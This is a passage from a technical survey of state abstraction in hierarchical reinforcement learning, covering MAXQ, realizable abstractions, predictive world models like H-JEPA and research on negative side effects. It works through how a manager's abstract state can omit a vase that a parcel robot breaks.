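The parcel robot's hall is also a funnel, because a trip through it always leaves the vase broken, even if the vase was whole before. The trip takes 4 steps whether the vase starts whole or broken, so discounting doesn't separate the two cases either. Root's value for finishing the remaining deliveries after a trip through the hall therefore doesn't depend on the vase's earlier condition. The vase's earlier condition does matter after a trip through the side passage if the reward penalises breakage and later trips might use the hall. Destroying something can make the world easier to abstract because the manager has fewer differences to track.

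### The price of ignoring context

MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best overall policy the hierarchy allows. The two can differ because the best policy for a subtask on its own may end in a state that is worse for the rest of the task.

Dietterich's example has two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room and must reach a goal in the right one. The subtask Exit ends at either door, and the designer treats the two as equally good, so the robot takes whichever is nearer. But the upper door is 2 steps from the goal and the lower door is 6, so from some cells the robot should use the upper door even though the lower one is nearer.

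The designer can correct this with a pseudo-reward, a bonus or penalty that a subtask receives when it stops and that affects only its own policy. Values of $-2$ and $-6$ for the two doors make Exit choose correctly, but only for one position of the goal. If the goal can move, Exit has to keep the goal's position in its state. Dietterich concludes that a subtask generally can't both ignore its context, which keeps it simple and reusable, and take part in the best overall policy.

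The same trade-off arises in the vase example. Suppose that "go to B" is a single subtask scored by its number of steps, and that an inspector deducts 10 at the later handover if the vase is broken. The recursively optimal worker goes through the hall, because the deduction comes after its subtask has ended. The total is $-14$, although the hierarchy also allows a policy that earns $-6$. More training doesn't help, because MAXQ-Q provably converges to the policy that earns $-14$.

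A pseudo-reward of $-10$ for arriving with a broken vase would fix this, as long as the worker's state includes the vase. Dietterich notes that if the state leaves the vase out, the pseudo-reward for an abstract end state has to be an average over the ground states it covers, weighted by how often the agent reaches them. Both routes then get the same average, as they did with one-step TD, and the hall still looks 2 points better.

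Dietterich suggests checking how much the learned values vary within each abstract state and refining the abstraction where they vary widely. In this example the values are $-10$ and 0, so the check would reveal the problem if the robot used both routes. Without an inspector or another penalty, the values would be equal and the check would find no difference.

### Testing the vase

Whether MAXQ lets a designer drop an unrewarded vase depends on a detail in the definition of Max Node Irrelevance. Let $x$ stand for the variables that a subtask keeps, $y$ for those it drops, and $N$ for the number of steps that an action takes. In the 1999 draft, Dietterich requires the transition probabilities to split as

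$$P(x', y', N \mid x, y, a) = P(y' \mid y, a)\; P(x', N \mid x, a).$$

For the parcel robot, $x$ is the position of the robot and the parcel, and $y$ is the condition of the vase. A step east breaks the vase only if the robot starts from the neighbouring cell. Whether the vase breaks therefore depends on $x$, so the split fails and the designer has to keep the vase even if the reward ignores it. This strict version would have kept the vase in the state in case someone later added a penalty, but until then the agent would have had no reason to act on it.

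In the published version, the first factor is $P(y' \mid x, y, a)$, so the kept variables may affect the dropped ones. If moves always succeed and each costs 1, the vase variable now passes the test, so the designer can drop it.

Dietterich doesn't discuss vases, and the next step extends his proof beyond what he states. Suppose moves sometimes slip sideways, and a robot passing beside the vase breaks it only if it slips onto the vase's cell. The new condition of the vase then depends on where the robot lands, so the probabilities don't split under the published definition either. But the proof needs less than the definition asks for:

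1. Solve the problem over the kept variables alone, and call the resulting values $\bar Q(x,a)$.
2. Insert these values into the equation for the full problem. Everything inside the sum now depends on $x'$ and $N$, and nothing depends on $y'$.
3. Sum over $y'$ first. What remains is the probability $P(x', N \mid x, y, a)$.
4. If this probability doesn't depend on $y$, the full equation reduces to the one that $\bar Q$ already solves. The solution is unique, so $\bar Q$ gives the correct values for the full problem.

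The upper level may therefore drop the vase from its state if the vase affects neither the rewards nor where the robot ends up and when. This condition covers only the dropped variable's effects on the variables that are kept, so it can hold even when the robot's movements have side effects such as breaking the vase.

A penalty for breaking the vase makes the reward for the step depend on the vase. The hall subtask then has to keep the vase variable, and under this condition so does every subtask above it, however small the penalty.

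A careful worker can also make the vase relevant to the manager, even when there is no penalty for breaking it. Suppose engineers program the hall worker to steer around an unbroken vase, which takes 5 steps instead of 4. The vase now affects the hall option's reward, so a manager that satisfies Max Node Irrelevance has to keep it. With a careless worker, the manager could ignore the vase without losing any reward.

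To check the five conditions, a designer only needs to examine the transitions, the rewards and pseudo-rewards, and the rules for when subtasks stop. Dietterich presents this as a practical advantage because the check requires little prior knowledge. It also means that a preference that changes none of these does not affect the result.

### Choosing which level takes the penalty

Sometimes the designer wants to drop a variable from a worker even though it affects the worker's reward. Dietterich considers a taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and receives $-20$ if it runs out before delivering the passenger. He argues that Navigate shouldn't need the fuel level because none of its moves can add fuel. But without the fuel level, Navigate's tables can't predict when the $-20$ will arrive. He calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem.

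Dietterich's remedy is to divide the reward by hand. Navigate still receives a penalty of 1 for each move, but Root receives the penalty for running out of fuel. Navigate can then ignore the fuel level while Root monitors it and decides when to refuel. Dietterich found this division straightforward in every problem he had studied, and left automating it to future work.

The division works for fuel because the shortest route to the target also uses the least fuel, so Navigate behaves well without the fuel variable. The shortest route to room B, however, goes through the vase. If the designer assigns the vase penalty to Root and drops the vase from the worker's state, Root needs separate options for the hall and the side passage. With only "go to B" available, Root would observe the vase and account for the penalty for breaking it, but couldn't change the route.

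### Options tied to blocks

MAXQ starts from subtasks and drops what each one doesn't need. Another approach starts from the abstraction $\phi$ and fits options to it. As Cipollone and colleagues explain, Abel and his co-authors introduced a suitable option, the $\phi$-relative option, in 2020. It starts within one block, stops as soon as the agent leaves that block, and can use every detail of the ground state while it runs.

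With such options, an abstraction that omits a great deal can still preserve value, in the sense that some policy over abstract states remains near-optimal for the given reward. A short argument gives the size of the loss. Suppose that each block has an option that is nearly optimal from every ground state in it: following the option and then acting optimally earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. Let the manager always choose that option, and let $L$ be its largest loss from any state. The first option costs at most $\varepsilon$. It lasts at least one step, so whatever is lost afterwards has a discount of at least $\gamma$:

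$$L \le \varepsilon + \gamma L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The manager does not need to know which ground state it is in, but the same option has to suit every state in the block. For one delivery with the vase penalty in force, an option that always takes the hall falls short by 8 when the vase is whole, and one that always takes the side passage falls short by 2 when the vase is broken. If the worker instead checks the vase and picks the route, it never falls short, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and the manager loses nothing by omitting the vase. If the reward has no term for the vase, always taking the hall also gives $\varepsilon = 0$.

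How the designer draws the blocks determines which level chooses the route and whether the manager can have a preference about it. If the hall and the side passage belong to the same block as room A, the whole trip to room B is a single option and the worker chooses the route. If each is a block of its own, entering either one ends an option, so the route appears in the manager's record and the manager can choose it. In the earlier parcel example, it didn't matter which room $\phi$ assigned to the cells in between, because options ended only in the rooms.

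### Realizable Abstractions

A partition and a set of options don't give the manager a model to plan with. Cipollone and colleagues observe that much earlier work, including the 2020 paper, provides only these, and they define an abstract decision process with its own rewards and transitions. Each abstract action in it represents a result that some option is supposed to achieve. The abstraction is realizable if the workers can achieve these results, at least approximately.

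A promise has two parts. One is the reward that the agent accumulates inside the block. The other is the block occupancy, which describes where the agent goes next and how soon. For an option $o$ that starts in ground state $s$, the occupancy of another block $x'$ is

$$h^o(x' \mid s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ leaves for } x' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

Write $\tilde V$ and $\tilde h$ for the reward and occupancy that the abstract model promises, and $V^o(s)$ for the reward that the option actually earns in the block. The abstract action is $(\alpha, \beta)$-realizable if a single option satisfies

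$$(1-\gamma)\big(\tilde V - V^o(s)\big) \le \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde h(x') - h^o(x' \mid s) \le \beta$$

for every next block $x'$ and every ground state $s$ through which the agent can enter. The option may do better than promised, but not much worse.

The requirement covers every entry state because the distance to the exit can vary a lot within a block. In one of the paper's examples, the agent needs 11 steps to reach the exit from one entry state and 21 from another. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted chances of leaving are about 0.57 and 0.34, omitting the factor $1-\gamma$. A promise of 0.6 is slightly too high for the first entry state and far too high for the second. This variation is also why the abstract model keeps track of the previous block.

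If every promise holds to within $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Cipollone and colleagues prove that the real value of an abstract policy falls below its predicted value by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta\,|\bar S|}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the number of abstract states and $\bar\gamma$ is the discount factor of the abstract model. This doesn't yet make the policy good, because a model that promised nothing would pass trivially. They therefore also require the abstraction to be admissible: for every option, some abstract action must promise at least as much as the option delivers. With both properties, carrying out the best abstract policy loses at most the same amount compared with the best ground policy.

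Take $\gamma = 0.95$, $\bar\gamma = 0.9$, three blocks, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.0001$. Then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.0025} + \frac{0.0001 \times 3}{0.0025 \times 0.1} = 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6.$$

The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the highest possible value is again 20 and the loss is at most 8% of that. This bound requires very small tolerances. With $\beta = 0.001$, the second term alone would be 12. Adding the vase to the manager's state would double the number of blocks and so double the second term, unless the finer blocks allowed a smaller $\beta$.

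The lower discount factor shortens the manager's horizon, but it isn't always available. Cipollone and colleagues show that it requires the agent to spend some time in each block and earn only sparse reward there. At $\bar\gamma = 0.9$, every option has to last at least 3 steps. Penalties make sparse reward harder to achieve. To fit the parcel robot's rewards between 0 and 1, a designer could give 0 for the step that breaks the vase, 1 for doing nothing and about 0.91 for an ordinary step. Almost every step then earns a high reward, so $\bar\gamma$ can't go below about 0.945.

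The occupancy covers only the exits. Cipollone and colleagues intend abstract transitions to reflect an option's external behaviour, whatever path it takes inside the block. The manager's model therefore represents the reward from a trip and where it ended, but not what the robot did on the way.

When breaking the vase is penalized, the definitions reveal when an abstraction omits it. Suppose the hall and the side passage are in the same block as room A, and the robot can enter that block with the vase either whole or broken. If the vase is already broken, the robot can exit through the hall in 4 steps without penalty, and admissibility requires an abstract action that guarantees such an exit. If the vase is whole, no option can meet this requirement, because the only 4-step route breaks the vase. With the rescaled rewards and the vase standing at the second step, $\alpha$ would have to be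 about 0.043. The bound would then allow a loss of at least 17 out of 20, so the designer can tell that the abstraction has left out something important.

The workers' learning algorithm can also push them towards the vase. Cipollone and colleagues' algorithm treats the promised exits as hard constraints and maximises the reward inside the block subject to them. The 6-step side passage's occupancy is 0.004 below the hall's, a gap 40 times the tolerance of 0.0001, so a worker assigned the 4-step promise has to take the hall even if breaking the vase carries a large penalty. The algorithm then lowers the abstract reward for that action, so the manager can learn to avoid it if the model also contains an action with a slower exit.

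None of these safeguards works if the reward has no term for the vase. The exits and the reward on every route are then the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so leaving the vase out adds nothing to $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Like the MAXQ conditions and the bound for block options, the theorem covers only the reward that the designer supplied. If the rest of the model is exact, the theorem guarantees zero loss for a robot that goes through the hall and breaks the vase on its first trip.

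## Manager states learned from skills or from prediction

Every criterion so far starts from a reward. A designer who wants to reuse one manager state for many tasks, including some that nobody has specified yet, must choose $\phi$ some other way. Some researchers start from the skills the agent already has. Others train the agent to predict the future, and the training determines what the state keeps. With either method, the lack of a penalty for breaking the vase is no longer a reason to leave the vase out of the state. Whether the state includes it depends on how the skills affect it in the first method, and on how easy it is to predict in the second.

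### Symbols built from skills

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) derived a manager's vocabulary from a fixed set of options. Their method builds yes-or-no symbols from the conditions under which each option can start and the states in which it leaves the world. These symbols are enough to check whether a plan will run, because the planner only needs to know whether each option can start where the previous one stopped. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) explains that each abstract state in this framework has a grounding, a probability distribution over the ground states the agent may be in. Unlike blocks, groundings can overlap, so one ground state may belong to several abstract states.

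A feature needs no symbol if no option tests or changes it. For the parcel robot, the colour of the hall carpet is such a feature, but the vase isn't. Both routes can start whether the vase is whole or broken, so no start condition refers to it. But the hall option breaks the vase, so a complete list of that option's effects includes it even if the reward has no term for it. Any other damage the robot does is also an effect of one of its skills, but damage by others may not be. If the robot has only the side passage and the cat breaks the vase, the vocabulary can omit the vase because no skill tests or changes it.

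To guarantee that plans made with the symbols are sound, the 2018 framework uses a condition called the strong subgoal property:

$$\Pr(s' \mid s, o) = \Pr(s' \mid o).$$

An option may end in the same distribution of states wherever it starts. The hall option does, since it always ends in room B with a broken vase. The side passage leaves the vase as it was, so its end state depends on whether the vase was already broken. A designer can handle this second kind of option by describing effects one variable at a time and listing only the variables that an option changes.

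### Predicting where a skill ends

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris extend the idea to abstract states that are vectors of continuous numbers. They call $\phi$ dynamics-preserving if, for every option $o$ and every reachable ground state $s$,

$$T(s' \mid s, o) = T(s' \mid \phi(s), o) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(I_o = 1 \mid s) = \Pr(I_o = 1 \mid \phi(s)),$$

where $T$ gives the distribution of ground states in which the option ends, and $I_o$ is 1 if the option can start. The abstract state has to predict as much about an option's outcome as the ground state does.

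The dynamics-preserving condition requires the abstract state to predict the entire next ground state, whereas bisimulation requires it to predict only the next block. After a trip through the side passage, the vase is whole if it was whole before and broken if it was broken before. An abstract state without the vase can't predict which, so an exactly dynamics-preserving $\phi$ has to keep the vase, with or without a penalty. By the same argument, it has to keep a carpet stain that varies from house to house, even though no skill tests or changes the stain. It can drop only differences that don't affect where any option ends or whether it can start.

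In one of Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris's experiments, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant walks through a maze. Its state has 29 numbers, and each of its eight options moves it a fixed distance in a compass direction. The learned abstract state contained a lot of information about the ant's position and the orientation of its torso but little about its joints, even though it had enough dimensions to store everything. This is probably because the position of the legs after a walk of many steps has little to do with how they started. In another experiment, the agent pushed a ball around a board with options that shift the ball a fixed distance. The abstract state kept the ball's position and lost its velocity.

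A learned $\phi$ satisfies the exact condition only approximately. Training maximises the mutual information between the option's outcome and the pair of abstract state and option, which measures how much the pair reveals about the outcome. If the vase is whole on one trip in ten, knowing whether it is whole provides at most 0.47 bits, whereas knowing a position spread evenly over 1,000 cells provides about 10. An encoder that lacks the capacity to represent everything could therefore omit the vase and barely reduce its training objective.

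#### The reward comes back in the value bound

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris place no condition on the reward, because one would limit how much $\phi$ can leave out. They treat the ground reward as the cost of running a skill and average it over the grounding. If $\phi$ is exactly dynamics-preserving, the abstract model's value for a policy equals the policy's true value averaged over the ground states the agent may be in.

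A further theorem bounds the error for an individual ground state. Suppose that, for every option and every ground state the agent may be in, the abstract reward is wrong by at most $e_R$ and the predicted outcome distribution by a total of at most $e_T$. Under any policy over abstract states, the value of an option computed from the abstract state then differs from its true value by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big(e_R + \gamma\, e_T\, V_{\max}\big),$$

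where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The bound is small only if the reward is nearly constant across the ground states that share an abstract state.

The parcel robot can satisfy the condition on dynamics and still fail the condition on rewards. In the earlier case, a caretaker puts out a vase before one random trip in ten. Suppose the caretaker also clears the hall before the robot reaches room B, whichever route it took. The state at the end of a trip then no longer depends on whether there was a vase at the start, so $\phi$ may drop the vase and $e_T = 0$. But a trip through the hall earns $-5$ on average and $-14$ when there is a vase, so $e_R = 9$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the bound is 180, which gives almost no protection, and the manager again breaks every vase.

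The designer specifies each new task as a set of goal states, which the method maps through $\phi$. The agent gets a bonus when its abstract state is in the mapped set. In the ant's maze, the same model was used for nine goals, all of them locations. If a user wanted the ant to stop in a certain corner with one leg raised, $\phi$ would map the matching states to roughly the same abstract states as the corner alone, so the agent would get the bonus whether or not the leg was raised.

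### Learned goals for a manager that sees everything

In another family of agents, the manager sets a goal for the worker as a point in a learned space. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study how much reward this costs. A function $f$ maps each state to a short vector. Every $c$ steps the manager picks a vector $g$, and the worker earns more reward the closer $f$ of its state comes to $g$. Each goal therefore induces some $c$-step behaviour, and the manager can use only behaviours that some goal induces. The sub-optimality of $f$ is the largest loss this restriction causes from any starting state:

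$$\text{SubOpt} = \sup_{s}\, \big[\, V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_{\text{hier}}}(s) \,\big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy when the manager may choose any $c$-step behaviour, and $\pi^*_{\text{hier}}$ is the best policy when it must choose a goal.

The bound depends on how well goals can reproduce behaviours. Suppose that for every behaviour there is a goal that leads to nearly the same distribution of states over the next $c$ steps. Nachum and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and take a weighted average over the $c$ steps. The weights in their theorem add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if the average mismatch is at most $\epsilon$, the result simplifies to

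$$\text{SubOpt} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\, R_{\max}\, \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^c)}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the coefficient on $R_{\max}\epsilon$ is 760 if the manager chooses at every step and about 95 if it chooses every ten steps ($c = 10$). The values of any two policies differ by at most $40R_{\max}$, so with $c = 10$ the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.42.

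This guarantee depends on the reward only through its maximum. Unlike the earlier guarantees, it holds for any state-dependent reward of that size, including a penalty added later for states with a broken vase.

This is possible because the manager's policy, $\pi_{\text{hi}}(g \mid s)$, takes the full state as input, not $f$. Nachum and colleagues call the representation a form of action abstraction, since it determines which goals the manager can set. If $f$ records only the room, the goal "room B" produces the same trip every time, probably through the hall. No goal makes the robot take the side passage, so the mismatch between a whole and a broken vase is 1 and the bound gives no protection. If $f$ records the robot's coordinates, the manager can place goals along the side passage whenever there is a vase in the hall, even though $f$ still omits the vase. These agents therefore don't test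 the claim that a manager can care only about what its abstract state keeps.

The guarantee covers the worst state and behaviour, but training averages over stored experience, so a rare behaviour that no goal can reproduce may hardly affect training. Stored experience can also let the task influence $f$, even when training uses no reward term. Nachum and colleagues trained $f$ this way in a maze where an ant had to push a small block to the end of a corridor. The learned vector responded far more strongly to the block's position than to the ant's. They point out that this suits the task, whose reward depends mainly on the block. The influence probably came through the data, which was collected by a policy that was learning to move the block.

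Later work, such as *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), still gives the manager the full state and the environment's reward, and learns only the space of goals. The paper's training objective places states one step apart close together and states many steps apart far from each other, which favours features that change slowly.

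### H-JEPA's separate state for each level

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent whose upper levels plan over a reduced state, where prediction determines the reduction. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, uses a neural network to turn each observation into a vector called a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. It never reconstructs the image and receives no reward.

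H-JEPA stacks several of these. Level 1 encodes camera images. Each higher level encodes the latent states of the level below at wider intervals and compresses the actions in between into a single macro-action. In the simulated tests, one step covers 5 time steps of the environment at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. Each level $\ell$ has its own training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = \text{mean of } \big\| \hat z^{(\ell)}_{t+1} - z^{(\ell)}_{t+1} \big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_\ell\, \text{SIGReg}(Z^{(\ell)}).$$

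The first term is the squared error of the predicted latent state. An encoder could bring it to zero by giving every image the same vector, so the second term pushes the latent states $Z^{(\ell)}$ towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution. Because the encoder and the predictor learn together, the encoder can also lower the loss by leaving out whatever the predictor gets wrong.

#### How the levels plan

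The user specifies the task with a picture of the goal. The top level, $L$, encodes this picture as $g^{(L)}$ and searches for the macro-actions that minimise

$$\big\| \hat z^{(L)}_{H} - g^{(L)} \big\|^2,$$

the distance between its last predicted state and the goal. Its first predicted state becomes a subgoal for the level below. That level searches over its own actions, but the planner passes the predicted result through the upper encoder $E^{(\ell+1)}$ before comparing it with the subgoal:

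$$\big\| E^{(\ell+1)}\big(\hat z^{(\ell)}\big) - \hat z^{(\ell+1),*} \big\|^2.$$

If level 2 does not represent a feature, two level-1 plans that differ only in that feature get the same score. Level 1 still represents the feature and can use it to predict what its actions will do, but no term in the cost refers to it directly.

There is an exception near the end of an episode, when the remaining plan is short and the agent skips the upper levels. In the two navigation tasks, it still measures the distance to the goal in the space of the highest level it skipped. In the two manipulation tasks, it switches to the active level's space, where the distance can include details that the upper levels lost.

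This kind of planner lacks one of the channels described earlier, the environment's reward. Suppose the parcel robot's owner supplies a picture of the parcel in room B with the vase standing whole in the background. If the encoder drops the vase from the top latent space, the plan through the hall and the plan through the side passage can end equally close to the goal, even though the picture expressed the owner's wish to keep the vase whole. For this kind of planner, it is almost literally true that a manager can have preferences only about what its abstract state keeps.

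#### What the upper levels lose

Zhang and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted probes to find out what information each level retains. The probes are small networks trained to predict a known quantity from a latent state. An error of 1 means a probe does no better than always guessing the average, and an error near 0 means it recovers the quantity accurately.

In Visual AntMaze, a version of the ant's maze with camera observations, the ant's body configuration became harder to recover at each higher level, while its position stayed easy to recover. In images decoded from the latent states, the leg pose also grew indistinct. In FourRoomDistractors, the agent is a dot that moves between four rooms while a second dot wanders without affecting the task. Higher levels retained less information about the second dot's position but preserved the agent's own.

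The wandering dot moves smoothly but jumps to a random place about once every 35 time steps. If the jumps occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one jump during a single prediction is 13% at level 1 and 68% at level 4. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that each level discards what it can't predict over its own horizon.

The effect doesn't occur in every environment. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast each feature varies and divided the fastest rate by the slowest. Level 2 lost information about the fast features in the three environments with ratios from 3.1 to 12.7, but lost little in the three with ratios from 1.2 to 1.6, which include pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) and lifting a cube (Cube). With only six environments, and none between 1.6 and 3.1, we can't locate a threshold. Speed is also an imperfect proxy for predictability because, as Zhang and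 colleagues note, a fast motion that repeats regularly can remain easy to predict.

By this pattern, there is a fair chance that the encoder will keep the parcel robot's vase in the manager's state. The vase stands still and changes at most once, and if the robot's position and action determine when it breaks, the encoder can keep it without adding to the prediction error. The encoder is more likely to drop the cat, which moves quickly and unpredictably like the second dot, even though an owner may well want the robot to keep away from it.

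#### Why forgetting the legs helped

On 50 tasks in Visual AntMaze, the success rate was 18% for a single-level planner, 39% with two levels, 73% with three, and 63% with four. The three-level hierarchy also used less computation than the single-level planner.

Part of the gain comes from the detail that higher-level states discard. Zhang and colleagues turned off the upper planners, let level 1 search alone, and changed only the latent space in which it measured the distance to the goal. With the level-2 space of a two-level model, success in the ant's maze was 31%. A level-1 distance is almost the same everywhere except close to the goal, so it gives the search little direction, while higher-level distances fall gradually along the corridors. Losing the ant's pose was harmless, and probably useful, because the test for success checks only whether the ant is near the right place.

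Other tasks show a different result. The table gives success rates for three-level models.

| Environment | Level 1 alone, level-1 distance | Level 1 alone, level-2 distance | Level 1 alone, level-3 distance | Full hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoomDistractors | 43.3% | 65.3% | 71.3% | 96.0% |
| Cube | 24.7% | 28.0% | 14.0% | 60.0% |
| Push-T | 30.7% | 28.0% | 24.7% | 17.3% |

In Cube, measuring distance at level 3 nearly halved success, even though the probes had found little loss of information at level 2. A feature can be recoverable from a latent state but contribute too little to the distance to affect which plan is chosen. In Push-T, the recorded episodes are short, so the three-level model was trained on only 58% as many transitions as the single-level one. Zhang and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the three-level model's poor result there.

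### One latent space for every level

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents HWM, a planner that divides a task in time without giving the upper level a coarser state. Its two levels predict over different horizons in the same latent space. The upper level minimises the distance to an encoded goal image, and the lower level tries to reach the first state the upper level predicts.

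Given a single goal picture, HWM picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 70% of attempts on a real robot arm, while a single-level planner never succeeded. In Push-T, with the goal 75 steps away, HWM succeeded in 61% of attempts and the single-level planner in 17%. Long plans can therefore improve a great deal even when the upper level's encoder discards no more information than the lower level's.

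Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs by training a version of HWM with the same code and data as H-JEPA. In the ant's maze, three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM. It had a smaller lead in Cube, and the two performed similarly in FourRoomDistractors and Push-T. Giving the manager a separate state that discards more information thus brought a large benefit only in the ant's maze, where the goal was a place and the state discarded the ant's pose.

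If HWM's shared space represents the vase, a plan that breaks the vase ends further from a goal picture that shows it whole, so the manager has some preference for sparing it. No person sets the strength of that preference, which depends on how far apart the encoder happens to place a broken vase and a whole one, compared with the distance it gives to being slightly off target. Details can also disappear in the prediction. The HWM paper attributes most failures on the robot to imprecise perception and near misses, and suggests that coarse subgoals may lack details the lower level needs.

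The search can undermine a preference even when the latent state represents it. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to a frozen single-level planner, again with one shared space. In Push-T with the goal 50 steps away, success fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. When they replaced the upper level's subgoals with real future states from recorded runs, success was 73.3%, so the lower level could follow good subgoals. The search, however, found macro-actions unlike any in the training data. For these, the model predicted an end state very close to the goal, but the predicted intermediate state was useless as a target. Keeping the search near macro-actions from real runs, and committing to the resulting sequence of subgoals, raised success to 64.0%. An unrestricted search could also settle on a plan that breaks a vase in the hall even though the model predicts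 the vase will stay intact.

In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) guard against this by drawing subgoals from a generative network trained on states that the agent can reach within a set number of steps. They also penalise unusual inputs to that network. The rest of the manager's cost function is again the distance to the goal, so these changes make plans more realistic but don't give the manager any other preferences.

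### When prediction keeps the scenery

The background never changes in the simulated tests. Zhang and colleagues also trained on DROID, a collection of videos of real robot arms in which the room, lighting and objects differ between episodes. There, prediction alone had the opposite effect, and the encoder kept the scene and discarded the moving arm. The background is constant within an episode, so it is perfectly predictable, and it varies enough between episodes to satisfy the Gaussian term. Zhang and colleagues prove that no regulariser that depends only on the overall distribution of latent states can rule out this outcome.

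Their remedy is an inverse-dynamics loss, which requires a small network to recover the action from two consecutive latent states. The network can't do this if the encoder drops the arm, but the loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping things that the robot's actions don't affect. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment by Sobal and colleagues on moving and stationary dots, where chance error was 0.235. An encoder trained on prediction located a stationary dot with an error of 0.066 but did no better than chance on the dot that the agent controlled (0.277). Training with inverse dynamics reversed this, with errors of 0.035 for the controlled dot and 0.272 for the stationary one.

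A state representation trained only on prediction would tend to keep a vase in a hall, possibly instead of the robot, because the vase is stationary until something hits it. Training only on inverse dynamics could lose the vase, since the robot's change of position is enough to show which way it moved. H-JEPA uses both losses on DROID, and the inverse-dynamics loss does not penalise keeping a vase. Whether the manager can distinguish a whole vase from a broken one may therefore depend on the balance between the two losses, which was chosen to make the arm follow an expert's path.

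### From hard to predict to hard to value

None of these papers tested human preferences. They measured success by whether an agent reached a goal, collected a task reward or followed an expert's path, and the probes in H-JEPA tested for quantities such as joint angles and dot positions. The claim that a manager cannot value something that is hard to predict is an inference, and it has weak points.

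Probes measure how well one kind of small network can recover a feature. A high error doesn't prove that the feature is absent, since another kind of network might still recover it. In most of the reported cases the feature also faded gradually, so an upper level may retain an imprecise version of it.

An agent can also have good reason to act on something it can't forecast. The parcel robot may be able to stop when the cat is in front of it even if it can't predict where the cat will be in 40 steps. Level 1 of H-JEPA would observe the cat, but its cost function prevents a direct preference about it. A plan that brushes against the cat and one that goes around it get the same score if both lead to the same level-2 state. An extra cost term measured in level 1's latent space could separate the two plans, although Zhang and colleagues did not try one for this purpose.

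## Side effects on features the agent's model omits

An extra penalty term can protect the cat only if someone knows in advance that the cat matters. Researchers who study side effects usually assume that nobody does, and that the agent damages something the designer left out of a model that is good enough for the task. Most of this research has been on single-level agents, so applying it to a manager is an inference. But a manager with an abstract state has much the same problem as a single-level agent with an incomplete model.

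### Incomplete models

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue that side effects arise because an agent's actions also affect aspects of the world that its model and objective leave out. A self-driving car that minimises travel time may speed through puddles and splash pedestrians, because its model doesn't include people's dislike of being splashed. Designers can't easily prevent such side effects because they can't foresee them all, the agent may be used in a different environment from the one where it was tested, and users differ in what they mind.

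An agent with a sound objective may still fail because its model omits something relevant. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and refused to move. The cars' model omitted the fact that edging forward would startle the birds, and engineers later added it.

The survey also separates observing an effect from recognising it as undesirable. A robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without any information that anyone minds, so the scratch is in its state but missing from its reward. If the robot's state has no variable for scratches, telling it that scratches are bad is much less useful. For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that most methods for avoiding side effects rely heavily on a state that contains the relevant features. They mention options, such as a reusable skill for pushing a box without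 scratching the walls, only as a direction for future work.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), an agent starts with a model of its task but no information about side effects. It collects feedback, fits a function that predicts the penalty for each action, and plans again with two objectives in strict order. The task comes first, but the agent may sacrifice up to a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack, to reduce side effects.

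The method finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, the second time with every harmful action disabled, and taking the difference between the two results. Suppose the parcel robot's reward counts only steps. Its best route takes 4 steps, or 6 if it may not break the vase, so the slack is 2. If disabling the harmful actions leaves no route, the side effect is unavoidable and a person has to set the slack.

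The experiments used two simulated worlds on 15-by-15 grids. In the first, an agent pushes a box to a goal as fast as possible. The penalty is 10 for pushing it over one type of surface, 5 for another, and 0 elsewhere. In the second, a car can drive slowly at a cost of 2 per move or fast at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The agent tried several kinds of feedback, and the table shows the results for cases where all side effects were avoidable.

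| Feedback | What the agent receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen states and actions | Large reduction with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | Disapproval of every harmful action | Large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | Disapproval of severe harm only | Less effective, since the agent doesn't learn about mild harm |
| Corrections | A better action whenever the agent is about to do harm | Effective with few samples |
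| Demonstrations | Complete runs by a person | More data didn't always reduce the harm |

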